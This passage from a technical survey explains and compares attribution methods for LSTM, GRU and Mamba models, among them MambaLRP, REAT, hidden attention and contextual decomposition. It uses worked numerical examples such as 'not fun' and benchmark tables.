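In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used this kind of modified gradient to explain Mamba models, which compute the parameters of each state update from the current input. They began with gradient times input and found three components where the relevance going in differed from the relevance coming out.

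The activation function SiLU, $y = x \, \sigma(x)$, is one example. At $x = 2$ its output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18 because the derivative also includes the change in $\sigma(x)$. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant in the backward pass makes the score 1.76, equal to the output.

The state update breaks conservation for a similar reason. Its parameters depend on the input, which adds terms to the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply a form of signal-take-all by holding these parameters constant at each step, so all the relevance goes to the previous state and the current input.

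The last component is a gate that multiplies the output of the state update, $z_A$, by a second vector computed from the same input, $z_B$. Once the other repairs are in place, the gradient counts this product exactly twice. The remedy is to hold half of it constant:

$$y = 0.5 \, (z_A \odot z_B) + 0.5 \, [z_A \odot z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

This amounts to the half rule, which did badly on LSTMs but worked better on Mamba than holding the gate constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two by altering the input step by step, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two curves of the logit. The half rule scored 1.978 on film reviews and 4.715 on photographs, compared with 1.577 and 3.592 for the constant gate.

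They attribute the advantage to the half rule better preserving the direction of the gradient. The type of gate probably matters too. An LSTM's gate lies between 0 and 1 and only scales the signal. Mamba's output gate ends in a SiLU, which can exceed 1 or be negative, and which maps 0 to 0. The gate can therefore carry content of its own, and relevance can pass through it without exploding, as it can in a logistic gate.

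The next table gives the same measure for Mamba models of three sizes that classify short biographies by medical occupation. MambaAttr treats the state update as a form of attention. "Basic LRP" has a special rule for normalisation layers but none of the three repairs.

| Method (higher is better) | 130 million weights | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.200 | −0.634 | −1.434 |
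| Integrated gradients | 1.296 | 1.065 | 1.937 |
| MambaAttr | 3.126 | 3.006 | 5.326 |
| Basic LRP | 2.217 | 3.456 | 5.305 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 4.234 | 7.083 |

On the largest model, MambaLRP scores about a third higher than either of the next two methods and takes roughly as much computation as gradient times input. Most of its gain comes from the repair of the state update. On film reviews, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577 without that repair, to 1.721 without the repair of the output gate, and to 1.943 without the one for SiLU. The biases still absorb some relevance, as they do in an LSTM.

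### Later rules, and a share for selection

Researchers are still adapting relevance rules to recurrent models. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) treats each LSTM cell as a small three-layer network and gives extra weight to positive connections when it passes relevance back. For Mamba models, *LaTIM* (2025) instead measures how much each earlier token contributes to each later one. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have examined explanations of Mamba models in depth.

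Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, return to the credit that MambaLRP withholds from the input-dependent parameters. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, deals only with image classifiers based on VMamba. Instead of dividing the logit, they divide the difference between the logits for the image and for a reference image. If a product $ab$ has factors $a^0$ and $b^0$ for the reference, and $\Delta$ stands for the change from the reference, the shares are

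$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \, \Delta b$$

These are also the Shapley values for the two factors. For "not good", suppose the reference has a gate of 0.9 and the same signal of 0.8. The rule then gives the gate 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.64, which is exactly the effect of "not". None of the rules that divide the value itself captured this effect.

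MambaLIFT scored slightly higher than MambaLRP when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with an average colour, with 4.16 against 3.88 on the smaller of two networks and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger. When they used blurred pixels instead, the two methods scored about the same. MambaLIFT took 3.2 seconds per image on the smaller network, even when it processed its four reference images together, while MambaLRP took 0.06. The results also depend strongly on the choice of reference. Pixel rankings obtained with a black reference image and with an average-colour one had a correlation of only 0.11.

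Kakati and Puhan also tested whether the shares of the input-dependent parameters predict what happens when those parameters change. They reset the parameters in one block of the network to their reference values and recorded the fall in the logit. Across images and blocks, the correlation between the shares and these effects was −0.09, although the shares added up to the explained difference almost perfectly. The shares and effects agreed closely only when the reference was almost identical to the image. For larger changes, the effect of resetting one factor depends on the values of the others, which a sum of separate shares can't represent.

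## Dividing the final state among the words

LRP propagates the logit back through every sum and product inside a recurrent step. A simpler family of methods divides only the final hidden state among the words. The logit is $z_c = U_c h_T$, so if $h_T$ is written as a sum of one vector per word, multiplying each vector by $U_c$ gives that word's score, and the scores add up to the logit.

### The naive split

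The most obvious vector for a word is the change in the state while the network reads it:

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_t - h_{t-1}), \qquad S_{\text{naive}}(x_t) = U_c (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The sum holds because every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, and $h_0 = 0$. If the text stopped at word $t$, the classifier would compute the logit $U_c h_t$, so each score is the change in this logit from one word to the next.

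The drawback is that gated networks forget. Du and colleagues write the update of a recurrent network in a general form,

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + e_t$$

where the keep-gate $a_t$ sets how much of each coordinate survives and $e_t$ is the new evidence at step $t$. In a GRU, $a_t$ is the update gate $u_t$, and $e_t$ is $(1 - u_t) \odot g_t$. Subtracting the old state from both sides gives

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = e_t - (1 - a_t) \odot h_{t-1}$$

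The last term is the part of the old state that the network discards at step $t$. The naive split assigns this loss to word $t$ and leaves earlier words with credit for evidence the network has since dropped. Suppose "fun" adds 0.8 to the running logit, and ten neutral words follow, each with a keep-gate of 0.9 and no evidence of its own. Only 0.28 of the 0.8 remains at the end, but the naive split gives "fun" 0.8 and spreads −0.52 over the ten neutral words.

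Real heat maps show similar noise. Du and colleagues found that the naive split gave negative scores to irrelevant words such as "partly" and "it" in a review that a GRU classified as positive with 99.2% confidence. Forgetting would produce this pattern, because the evidence a GRU discards from a positive review is mostly positive.

### The REAT score

REAT follows each word's evidence to the end of the text. Substituting the update into itself gives, after three words,

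$$h_3 = e_3 + a_3 \odot e_2 + a_3 \odot a_2 \odot e_1$$

The evidence from word 1 has passed through two keep-gates and the evidence from word 3 through none. For a text of any length, let $P_t = a_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_T$ be the product of all keep-gates after word $t$, with $P_T = 1$. Then

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \odot P_t, \qquad S_{\text{REAT}}(x_t) = U_c \big[ (h_t - a_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot P_t \big]$$

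The score uses $h_t - a_t \odot h_{t-1}$ in place of $e_t$, so it needs only the hidden states and keep-gates from one forward pass. The published code for the method, *REAT* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019), requires Python 2.7 and PyTorch 0.3, so developers with current software will probably have to rewrite it.

The arithmetic can be shown with the phrase "fun but tedious" and a GRU that has a single hidden unit and an output weight of 2 for the positive class. For simplicity, each word's keep-gate and candidate don't depend on the words before it. After "fun" the state is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. After "but" it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and after "tedious" it is 0.4 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.396. The logit is twice that, −0.792.

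| Word | Keep-gate | Candidate | State | Naive score | REAT score | Effect of omitting the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| but | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.032 |
| tedious | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.396 | −1.512 | −1.08 | −1.512 |
| Sum | | | | −0.792 | −0.792 | −1.256 |

For "fun", the REAT score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288. The naive split scores "fun" 0.512 higher, "but" 0.08 lower and "tedious" 0.432 lower, so the total is the same.

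The last column compares the logit for the full text with the logit when the word is omitted. It matches REAT for "fun" and the naive split for "tedious". "Tedious" lowers the logit by adding negative evidence of its own (−1.08) and by closing the keep-gate on earlier praise (−0.432). REAT records the second effect only as a lower score for "fun". Its scores therefore correctly describe what the final state contains, but they can understate how much a word changed the outcome. Signal-take-all has the same limitation when "not" acts through a gate.

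The naive split attributes ordinary decay to neutral words, which is probably the more serious fault for long reviews. In Du and colleagues' faithfulness test, REAT scored higher than the naive split on the GRU, LSTM and bidirectional GRU.

In a bidirectional network, a word's score is the sum of its forward share and its backward share. In the backward network, the keep-gate products run from each word to the start of the text. Suppose the backward network in the example has the same gates, candidates and output weight. It reads "tedious but fun", ends with a state of 0.157, and gives "tedious" −0.486, "but" 0 and "fun" 0.8. Adding the two directions gives "fun" 1.088 and "tedious" −1.566, for a logit of −0.478. Each word now comes late in one of the two readings, so early words lose less to forgetting.

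### An exact sum of entangled parts

For a GRU, the REAT scores add up to the logit exactly, with no baseline and no stabiliser. That is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Since $a_t \odot P_t = P_{t-1}$, each score is a difference of two terms:

$$S_{\text{REAT}}(x_t) = U_c (h_t \odot P_t) - U_c (h_{t-1} \odot P_{t-1})$$

When we add the scores, all terms except $U_c h_T$ cancel, whatever values we use for the keep-gates. Setting every gate to 1 gives the naive split, and setting every gate to 0 assigns the whole logit to the last word. The argument for REAT must therefore be that it uses the gate values the network applied.

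In a real GRU, the gates and the candidate also depend on the previous state, so the evidence that REAT credits to a word already reflects the words before it. Consider a GRU with two hidden units that reads "not fun". The first unit has an output weight of 2. The second has an output weight of 0 and records that a negation has occurred. When the second unit is active, it changes the first unit's candidate for "fun" from 0.8 to −0.8. With a keep-gate of 0.5, the first unit ends at −0.4 and the logit is −0.8. REAT gives "fun" the whole −0.8 and "not" a score of 0, even though the logit would be +0.8 without "not".

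LRP would trace relevance back to "not" through the previous state, but REAT stops at the candidate and attributes it entirely to the current word. This saves computation and avoids the unstable divisions inside the step, but a negation can get no credit for reversing the next word.

### Two versions for the LSTM

An LSTM's cell state follows the same kind of update as a GRU's hidden state, with the forget gate controlling how much of the old state is kept. The LSTM then computes its hidden state by applying tanh to the cell state and multiplying the result by the output gate. Because tanh is nonlinear, dividing the cell state into a sum of word contributions does not directly divide the hidden state in the same way.

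Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had dealt with this problem two years before REAT. Their scores are factors that multiply to $\exp(z_c)$, so a factor of 1 means that a word has no effect. Taking logarithms turns them into scores that add up to the logit. The first version, the cell difference, is a naive split of the cell state:

$$S_{\text{diff}}(x_t) = U_c \big[ o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})) \big]$$

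Murdoch and Szlam found that it produced many false positives, because it ignores what the forget gates do after word $t$. Their second version, the cell decomposition, first works out how much of each word's contribution is left in the final cell state. With $F_t = f_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_T$,

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

They then add these contributions from left to right and score each word by the change in the tanh:

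$$S_{\text{cell}}(x_t) = U_c \big[ o_T \odot (\tanh(F_t \odot c_t) - \tanh(F_{t-1} \odot c_{t-1})) \big]$$

Here $F_t \odot c_t$ is the total that words 1 to $t$ leave in the final cell state.

Murdoch and Szlam trained an LSTM to answer questions about films from Wikipedia articles, collected phrases with consistently high scores, and used them as rules in a simple pattern matcher. The LSTM answered 80.1% of the questions correctly. Rules from the cell decomposition, which accounts for forgetting, answered 74.3% correctly, compared with 69.4% for rules from the cell difference and 57.4% for rules from gradients. In an article about the film *West Is West*, the cell decomposition highlighted "it stars" and the actor's name, and gave most other words a factor of 1. The cell difference gave widely varying scores throughout the article.

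Dividing the final state in left-to-right order can give words unequal scores even when they contribute equally. If two words each contribute 1 to the final cell state and the output gate is fully open, the first gets $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and the second gets $\tanh(2) - \tanh(1) = 0.202$. Shapley values would average over both orders and give each word 0.482.

Du and colleagues wanted one formula for all recurrent networks, so they approximated the LSTM's hidden state instead. They replaced $c_t$ with $h_t / o_t$, which amounts to ignoring the tanh, and obtained the keep-gate

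$$a_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}$$

This ratio is not a true gate, because it can exceed 1. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an output gate that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 3.6, although the general form of REAT assumes values between 0 and 1. The large values do less harm than one might expect. In the product over all later steps, each output gate in the middle appears once above the line and once below, and cancels. What remains is

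$$S_{\text{REAT}}(x_t) = U_c \big[ o_T \odot (F_t \odot \tanh(c_t) - F_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})) \big]$$

The two LSTM methods therefore differ only in whether the tanh comes before or after the forgetting. They nearly agree when the cell state is small, because tanh is almost linear near zero. When the cell state is large, REAT can credit the wrong word. Suppose "fun" brings a cell to 3, and the next word is neutral, adding nothing to the cell, and its forget gate is 0.5. The cell ends at 1.5, and with an open output gate the hidden state is $\tanh(1.5) = 0.905$. The cell decomposition attributes all of this to "fun". REAT attributes $0.5 \times \tanh(3) = 0.498$ to "fun" and the remaining 0.408 to the neutral word. Du and colleagues did not include the cell decomposition in their comparison, so their results do not show how often such cases occur in trained networks.

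### A phrase score is the sum of its word scores

Du and colleagues also define a score for a phrase that runs from word $q$ to word $r$:

$$S(x_{q \dots r}) = U_c \big[ (h_r - a_q \odot \cdots \odot a_r \odot h_{q-1}) \odot P_r \big]$$

It compares the state after the phrase with what is left of the state before it, then applies the later keep-gates. The formula looks as if it treats the phrase as a unit, but it always equals the sum of the word scores. To prove this, write $R_t = U_c (h_t \odot P_t)$. Each word score is then $R_t - R_{t-1}$, as shown above, and adding the scores from $q$ to $r$ leaves

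$$\sum_{t=q}^{r} S_{\text{REAT}}(x_t) = R_r - R_{q-1} = U_c (h_r \odot P_r - h_{q-1} \odot P_{q-1})$$

Since $P_{q-1} = a_q \odot \cdots \odot a_r \odot P_r$, the right-hand side is the phrase score. In the example, "but tedious" gets −1.08 either way. The proof doesn't rely on any property of the keep-gates, so it also covers the LSTM version. It applies separately to each direction of a bidirectional network.

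The scores are fast to compute because one forward pass yields every $R_t$, and the score of any phrase is the difference between two of them (with $R_0 = 0$).

The phrase score contains no information beyond the word scores. To compare methods on whole sentences, Du and colleagues added up the word scores from gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, and argued that errors in those scores accumulate. REAT's sentence scores are also sums, so its better results in that test must come from better word scores.

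REAT's word scores include the effects of how words combine, but don't show them separately. In "not fun", "not" scores 0 and "fun" scores −0.8, which gives the right total for that network, −0.8. The score of "fun" includes both the word's own meaning and its interaction with "not". From a single text, a reader can't tell whether the two words contributed independently or "not" reversed the meaning of "fun". A researcher could detect the interaction by comparing the scores of "fun" in texts with and without a negation.

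### Linear state updates in Mamba

The state update of a Mamba layer has no tanh, and its gates do not depend on the previous state. For one coordinate of the layer's input, which the literature calls a channel, the layer keeps a small state vector $h_t$ and computes

$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$x_t$ is the channel's input at position $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. The layer computes the vectors $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its inputs at that position. $A_t$ is the keep-gate, $B_t$ controls what enters the state, and $C_t$ controls what passes from the state to the output. A single step size $\Delta_t$ affects both how much of the old state is kept and how much new input is written, since $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $B_t$ is proportional to $\Delta_t$. If the trained constant $A$ is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a step size of 2 keeps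 14% and gives the new input 20 times the weight it has at 0.1.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this update. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the second output is $y_2 = C_2 (A_2 \odot B_1) x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2$, and in general

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} m_{t,j} \, x_j, \qquad m_{t,j} = C_t \, (A_t \odot \cdots \odot A_{j+1} \odot B_j)$$

This is the REAT sum with $C_t$ in place of the output weights. If "fun" enters the state as 0.4, the later keep-gates are 0.9 and 0.4, and $C_3$ is 2, the share of "fun" is again 0.288. The result is cleaner than in a GRU in one respect, because within the recurrence the word at position $j$ adds $B_j x_j$, which does not depend on what the state already holds.

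Ali and colleagues call the numbers $m_{t,j}$ hidden attention, because they weight earlier positions as attention weights do. Unlike ordinary attention weights, they can be negative and need not sum to 1. They also change with the text, whereas older state-space layers keep $A$, $B$ and $C$ constant and so apply the same weights to every input. The product of keep-gates suggests that nearby positions usually count most, and Ali and colleagues saw this in image classifiers, where the patches closest to the token the classifier reads had the most influence.

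These weights are far too numerous to inspect. A small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix of weights, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels to get one map. If a word has a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another, the average is 0, although both channels carry the word forward.

### The rest of the layer

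The unrolled sum covers only the state update. A Mamba layer also contains a SiLU activation, an output gate and a short convolution that mixes each position with the few before it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extends the sum to these parts. Like MambaLRP, the method holds the factor $\sigma(x)$ in SiLU fixed. It also treats the output gate as a fixed multiplier, and combines everything into one matrix per channel. The same approach covers Mamba-2, whose normalisation becomes another multiplier, and two other families of recurrent language models, Griffin and RWKV. The method ignores biases, and a word gets no credit for its effect on the fixed multipliers, much as a gate gets none under signal-take-all.

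The extension improved the explanations. In one test on photographs, Zimerman and colleagues masked the highest-scoring pixels first and measured accuracy as they did so, which means lower is better. For maps that combined all layers, the result fell from 18.8 with the earlier weights to 12.8 with the extension. When they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, where higher is better, it rose from 41.9 to 50.0. They also compared maps with the outlines of objects in photographs. The full method classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 75.1% without the gate, 70.0% without the convolution and 79.3% without the activation. Matching an object's outline makes a map plausible, but the network may still rely on the background.

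*LaTIM* splits the layer's output into one vector per earlier token, so a later step can compare each vector with the output of a chosen word. The split is approximate because the convolution is followed by a nonlinear activation, SiLU. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution's output, SiLU turns the total of 2 into 1.76, but applied to each token separately it gives 0.73, or 1.46 in all. LaTIM still applies SiLU to each token separately because the alternatives tested, such as Taylor expansions, were worse. In a Mamba-2 model with 48 layers, the error averaged 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the second and 0.57 in the last.

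Retraining the model without the activation eliminated the error and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 instead of 83.4 on COMET, an automatic quality score). Zimerman and colleagues' fixed multipliers avoid the error without retraining. Each of the two tokens gets 0.88, and the sum is exact.

A copying task directly tests the shares, because a model that repeats a string must take each token from a known position. For small Mamba-2 models, *LaTIM* reports an average precision (1 is perfect) of 0.86 for its best variant and 0.49 for the hidden attention of Ali and colleagues. The scores came from the one layer where the model had learned to copy.

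### Stacked layers

Language models stack dozens of such layers, and only the first receives words. In every later layer, $x_j$ is a mixture of the words up to position $j$. Suppose the vector at position 2 after the first layer is 80% word 1 and 20% word 2, and the second layer takes its whole output from position 2. If we read the second layer's weights as shares for words, word 2 gets 100%, although it contributed only 20%. Applying REAT to the top layer of a stacked GRU causes the same problem, because the shares it computes belong to positions rather than words.

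Multiplying the layers' matrices corrects the percentages in this example. Ali and colleagues do this with attention rollout, which adds an identity matrix to each layer's average weights to represent the direct path around the layer, then multiplies the resulting matrices. To explain a particular class, they also multiply the weights by gradients and keep only the positive part, which removes evidence against the class.

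The product still treats every weight as fixed. The dependence on earlier words was absent from a single state update, but it returns with two or more layers. A later layer computes its keep-gates from the output of the layer below, which depends on all the earlier words. A negation can therefore change how the later layer treats "fun" without getting any credit for it.

Combining contributions across all layers does not always give a better map than using a single layer. *LaTIM* compared its scores with human word alignments for German–English translation. For a Mamba model with 370 million weights, the error rate was 0.44 with the best single layer and 0.69 with all layers combined. MambaLRP, which also combines the layers, reached 0.47. Human alignments show which words correspond in meaning, so a map that matches them less well could still be faithful to the model.

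Many recent language models complicate this further by mixing recurrent layers with ordinary attention. Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, for example, have one attention layer for every few recurrent ones. The two kinds of layer seem to do different work. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that hybrids predicted names and comments in program code better than pure transformers did. The advantage was smaller for closing brackets and almost absent for long repeated passages, which a transformer can copy through attention.

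An explanation based on one kind of layer would therefore be incomplete. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested hybrids on looking up an entry in a dictionary given in the prompt, a task that the attention layers can in principle solve by reading the entry directly. Removing only the earliest recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 0.05 or less in every model studied. The paper proposes that the recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers search with. A map of the attention weights could show which entry the model looked up, but not how the words of the question led it there.

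## Scores for phrases and for how words combine

A sum of word scores, such as REAT's score for "not fun", can't show that one word reversed the effect of the other. The GRU in that example has a logit of 0.8 for "fun" alone, 0 for "not" alone and −0.8 for the phrase. Word-level attribution reduces these three numbers to two scores. Shapley values give "not" −0.8 and "fun" 0, and omission gives them −1.6 and −0.8. A second network that subtracts 0.8 whenever it reads "not" and ignores "fun" has the same Shapley values, although it has learned nothing about negation.

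What separates the two networks is the interaction score, the score of a phrase minus the scores of its parts:

$$I(A, B) = S(AB) - S(A) - S(B)$$

For the first network it is −0.8 − 0 − 0.8 = −1.6, and for the second it is 0. Readers also need phrase scores when a text contains a contrast. If a review praises an actress in one clause and complains about her choices in the next, a reader wants a score for each clause.

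### Splitting the state in two

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition (CD) to compute such scores for an LSTM. The user chooses a phrase, and the method runs the network over the whole text while keeping two accounts of each state:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The β parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ parts hold everything that involves other words, even partly. All four parts start at zero. At the end of the text, $U_c \beta_T$ is the phrase's score for class $c$. Scoring each phrase takes a separate pass through the text.

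The difficulty lies in the gates and the candidate. With the previous state in two parts, the input gate is

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

The logistic function of a sum is not the sum of the logistic functions, so CD needs a rule that gives each of the four terms a share $L$ of the result. Murdoch and Szlam had added contributions in the order of the words, but these four terms have no natural order. CD therefore uses Shapley values, which average over all orders. For tanh and two terms,

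$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

Murdoch and colleagues divide the tanh of a sum among its terms, a step they call linearisation. Each term's share is the average change it makes to the output over the possible orders of adding the terms. In $\tanh(1 - 0.5)$, adding 1 first raises the output from 0 to 0.762, and adding it second raises the output from −0.462 to 0.462, a gain of 0.924. Its share is the average of the two gains, 0.843. The term −0.5 changes the output by −0.462 when added first and by −0.299 when added second, so its share is −0.381. The two shares add up to 0.462, which is $\tanh(0.5)$. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they considered only orders in which the bias comes first.

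### Which products belong to the phrase

Once the gates and the candidate are written as sums, CD can multiply out the products in the memory update. The product $i_t \odot g_t$ becomes a sum of 16 terms, and $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ becomes a sum of eight. CD assigns each term to one of the two accounts.

| Factors of the product | Account |
|---|---|
| Both from the phrase | Phrase (β) |
| One from the phrase, one from a bias | Phrase (β) |
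| One from the phrase, one from other words | Rest (γ) |
| Both from biases | Rest (γ) |
| None from the phrase | Rest (γ) |

When the current word belongs to the phrase, 11 of the 24 products go to β. The phrase's share of the old memory, for example, is

$$\beta^f_t = \big[L(W_f x_t) + L(V_f \beta_{t-1}) + L(b_f)\big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$

When the current word lies outside the phrase, CD assigns the term $L(W_f x_t)$ to the part that comes from outside the phrase. Finally, CD divides the tanh of the cell state in the same way and multiplies both parts by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because splitting it did not improve their results. Other words can therefore still scale the phrase's score through that gate.

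These rules give the gate in "not good" a role that LRP could not. As before, "good" has a candidate value of 0.8, and "not" lowers the input gate from 0.9 to 0.1. Suppose the 0.9 comes from the gate's bias alone. With the bias first, the bias has a share of 0.9 and "not" has a share of −0.8. Multiplying out gives

$$0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.9 \times 0.8 + (-0.8) \times 0.8 = 0.72 - 0.64$$

If the chosen phrase is "good", its account receives 0.72, and the −0.64 goes to the rest because it involves "not". If the phrase is "not", its account receives nothing. If the phrase is "not good", its account receives both products, which sum to 0.08. The interaction score is 0.08 − 0.72 − 0 = −0.64, the amount by which "not" reduced the memory. However, the word scores no longer add up to the output, because 0.72 + 0 is not 0.08. Conservation holds only for the two accounts of a single phrase.

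### Tests on reviews that change direction

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (87.2% accuracy) and another on Yelp reviews (95.4% accuracy). They first compared each method's scores for single words with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same data. The Yelp classifier gives "favorite" a more positive weight than 93% of words, but in the phrase "used to be my favorite", every method they tried except contextual decomposition (CD) scored the word as neutral or negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

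To see whether this held more widely, they searched the Yelp data for strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a part with the opposite sentiment. CD clearly separated the scores of positive and negative parts, while the other methods gave both almost the same distribution of scores.

They then collected longer passages from the Treebank, in which people have labelled phrases as well as whole reviews. Each passage made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the full review. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score. The last column of the table shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well the scores separate positive passages from negative ones. A value of 0.74 means that, at the best threshold, the share of positive passages scoring above it is 74 percentage points higher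 than the share of negative passages.

| Method | Correlation with linear weights, Treebank | Correlation with linear weights, Yelp | Separation of passages, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

The separation test favours methods that measure a phrase's sentiment by itself, whereas leave-one-out measures the phrase's effect on a particular output. If a network has learned that "used to be my favorite" is a complaint, removing "favorite" may well make the text less negative, and a negative score for the word is then correct. A low value in the last column therefore doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful.

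The linear weights are also a doubtful standard. Arras and colleagues object that a linear classifier ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. The better the LSTM uses them, the less its word scores should resemble the linear weights. They extend the objection to classifiers that use short word sequences and to human phrase labels, because neither considers the rest of the sentence. Agreement with such standards makes CD's scores plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

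The negation test relies less on outside standards for its scores, although it still uses labels to find the examples. Murdoch and colleagues looked for phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negation comes before a positive or negative expression, such as "isn't a bad film" or "isn't very interesting". To get an interaction score, they subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated expression from the score of the whole phrase. These interaction scores differed clearly between negated positive and negated negative expressions, and lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. Murdoch and colleagues plotted these results but gave no error rate, and they took the phrases from the training set.

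CD also gives each phrase a vector, $\beta_T$, which can be compared with the vectors of other phrases. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", so the LSTM seems to represent different negations of criticism in similar ways.

### A movable boundary

The interaction score depends on whether products that mix the phrase with other words are counted toward the phrase or toward the rest. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, changed this assignment because they studied how an LSTM chooses between singular and plural verbs. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. Counting every product of the subject and later words toward the rest would discard much of what the subject contributed.

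The loss can grow quickly with distance. Suppose every forget gate after a phrase is 0.9, of which 0.7 comes from the bias and 0.2 from the current word. After ten words, about 35% of the phrase's content remains in the memory, but CD credits the phrase with only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

Jumelet and colleagues therefore count a mixed product as the phrase's own if the phrase supplies the content and other words supply the gate, but not the other way round. They took the idea from signal-take-all in LRP. For "not good", this rule adds the −0.64 to the score of "good", which becomes 0.08. The whole phrase also scores 0.08, so the interaction score changes from −0.64 to 0, although the network is the same. A researcher who reports an interaction score has to state the convention, and scores computed under different conventions can't be compared.

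The order of the terms also affects the scores. Jumelet and colleagues point out that always putting the bias first makes its share independent of the other terms and relatively large. If the bias instead takes every position in turn, and also keeps the constant $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ that belongs to no term, "good" scores 0.60 instead of 0.72 and the interaction is −0.52 instead of −0.64. When Jumelet and colleagues switched to all orders, they got different numbers but reached the same conclusions. One was that the biases themselves carry information. On simple sentences, the share of the prediction that came from the gates' biases favoured the right verb in 97.3% of singular cases and 32.7% of plural ones, so the network treats the singular as its default.

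Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, found that CD's shares add up almost perfectly in practice, with an average discrepancy of less than 0.001% at the logits. They warn that this figure doesn't measure errors in how CD divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words, since changing those words can change the phrase's part. Arras and colleagues suspect that the division becomes inaccurate when gates are saturated, which may be why CD failed a subtraction test that gradient times input passed.

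There is some evidence that the interactions reflect real structure. Saphra and Lopez measured the size of the interaction between two groups of words, $A$ and $B$, relative to their joint contribution to the hidden state:

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{AB} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{AB} \rVert}$$

The value should be higher for "piece of cake", meaning an easy task, than for "slice of cake", whose words keep their separate meanings. The experiment tested grammar rather than idioms, using an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Among word pairs the same distance apart in the sentence, those with a closer grammatical connection generally had a higher value. The measure had no access to the grammatical analysis, so this pattern must come from the network's states. The pattern is an average over many pairs, so it doesn't validate the score of any particular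 phrase.

### Building a hierarchy

A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases, most of which are of no interest. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) proposed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which chooses phrases to display and arranges them in a tree. ACD computes the CD score of each word, selects the words with scores near the top, and forms candidates by adding one neighbouring word to each selected group. It ranks each candidate by how much its score exceeds that of the group it grew from, and repeats until it has selected every word. For "not very good", the tree shows "very" strengthening "good", and then "not" turning "very good" negative.

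The ranking score equals the interaction between the group and the added word plus the word's own score, because it subtracts the score of the original group but not that of the word. A strongly positive neighbour can therefore be added early even if it doesn't interact with the group. Groups also consist of adjacent words, so the tree can't join "either" with a distant "or" without including everything between them.

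Singh and colleagues used the tree to examine a review that an LSTM had wrongly classified as positive. ACD scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. It scored the two combined as positive, which they took as a sign that the LSTM had learned a wrong interaction. That diagnosis holds only if the combined score is higher than the sum of the two separate scores. If the praise outweighed the criticism, the total would be positive without any interaction, and the remedy would be different.

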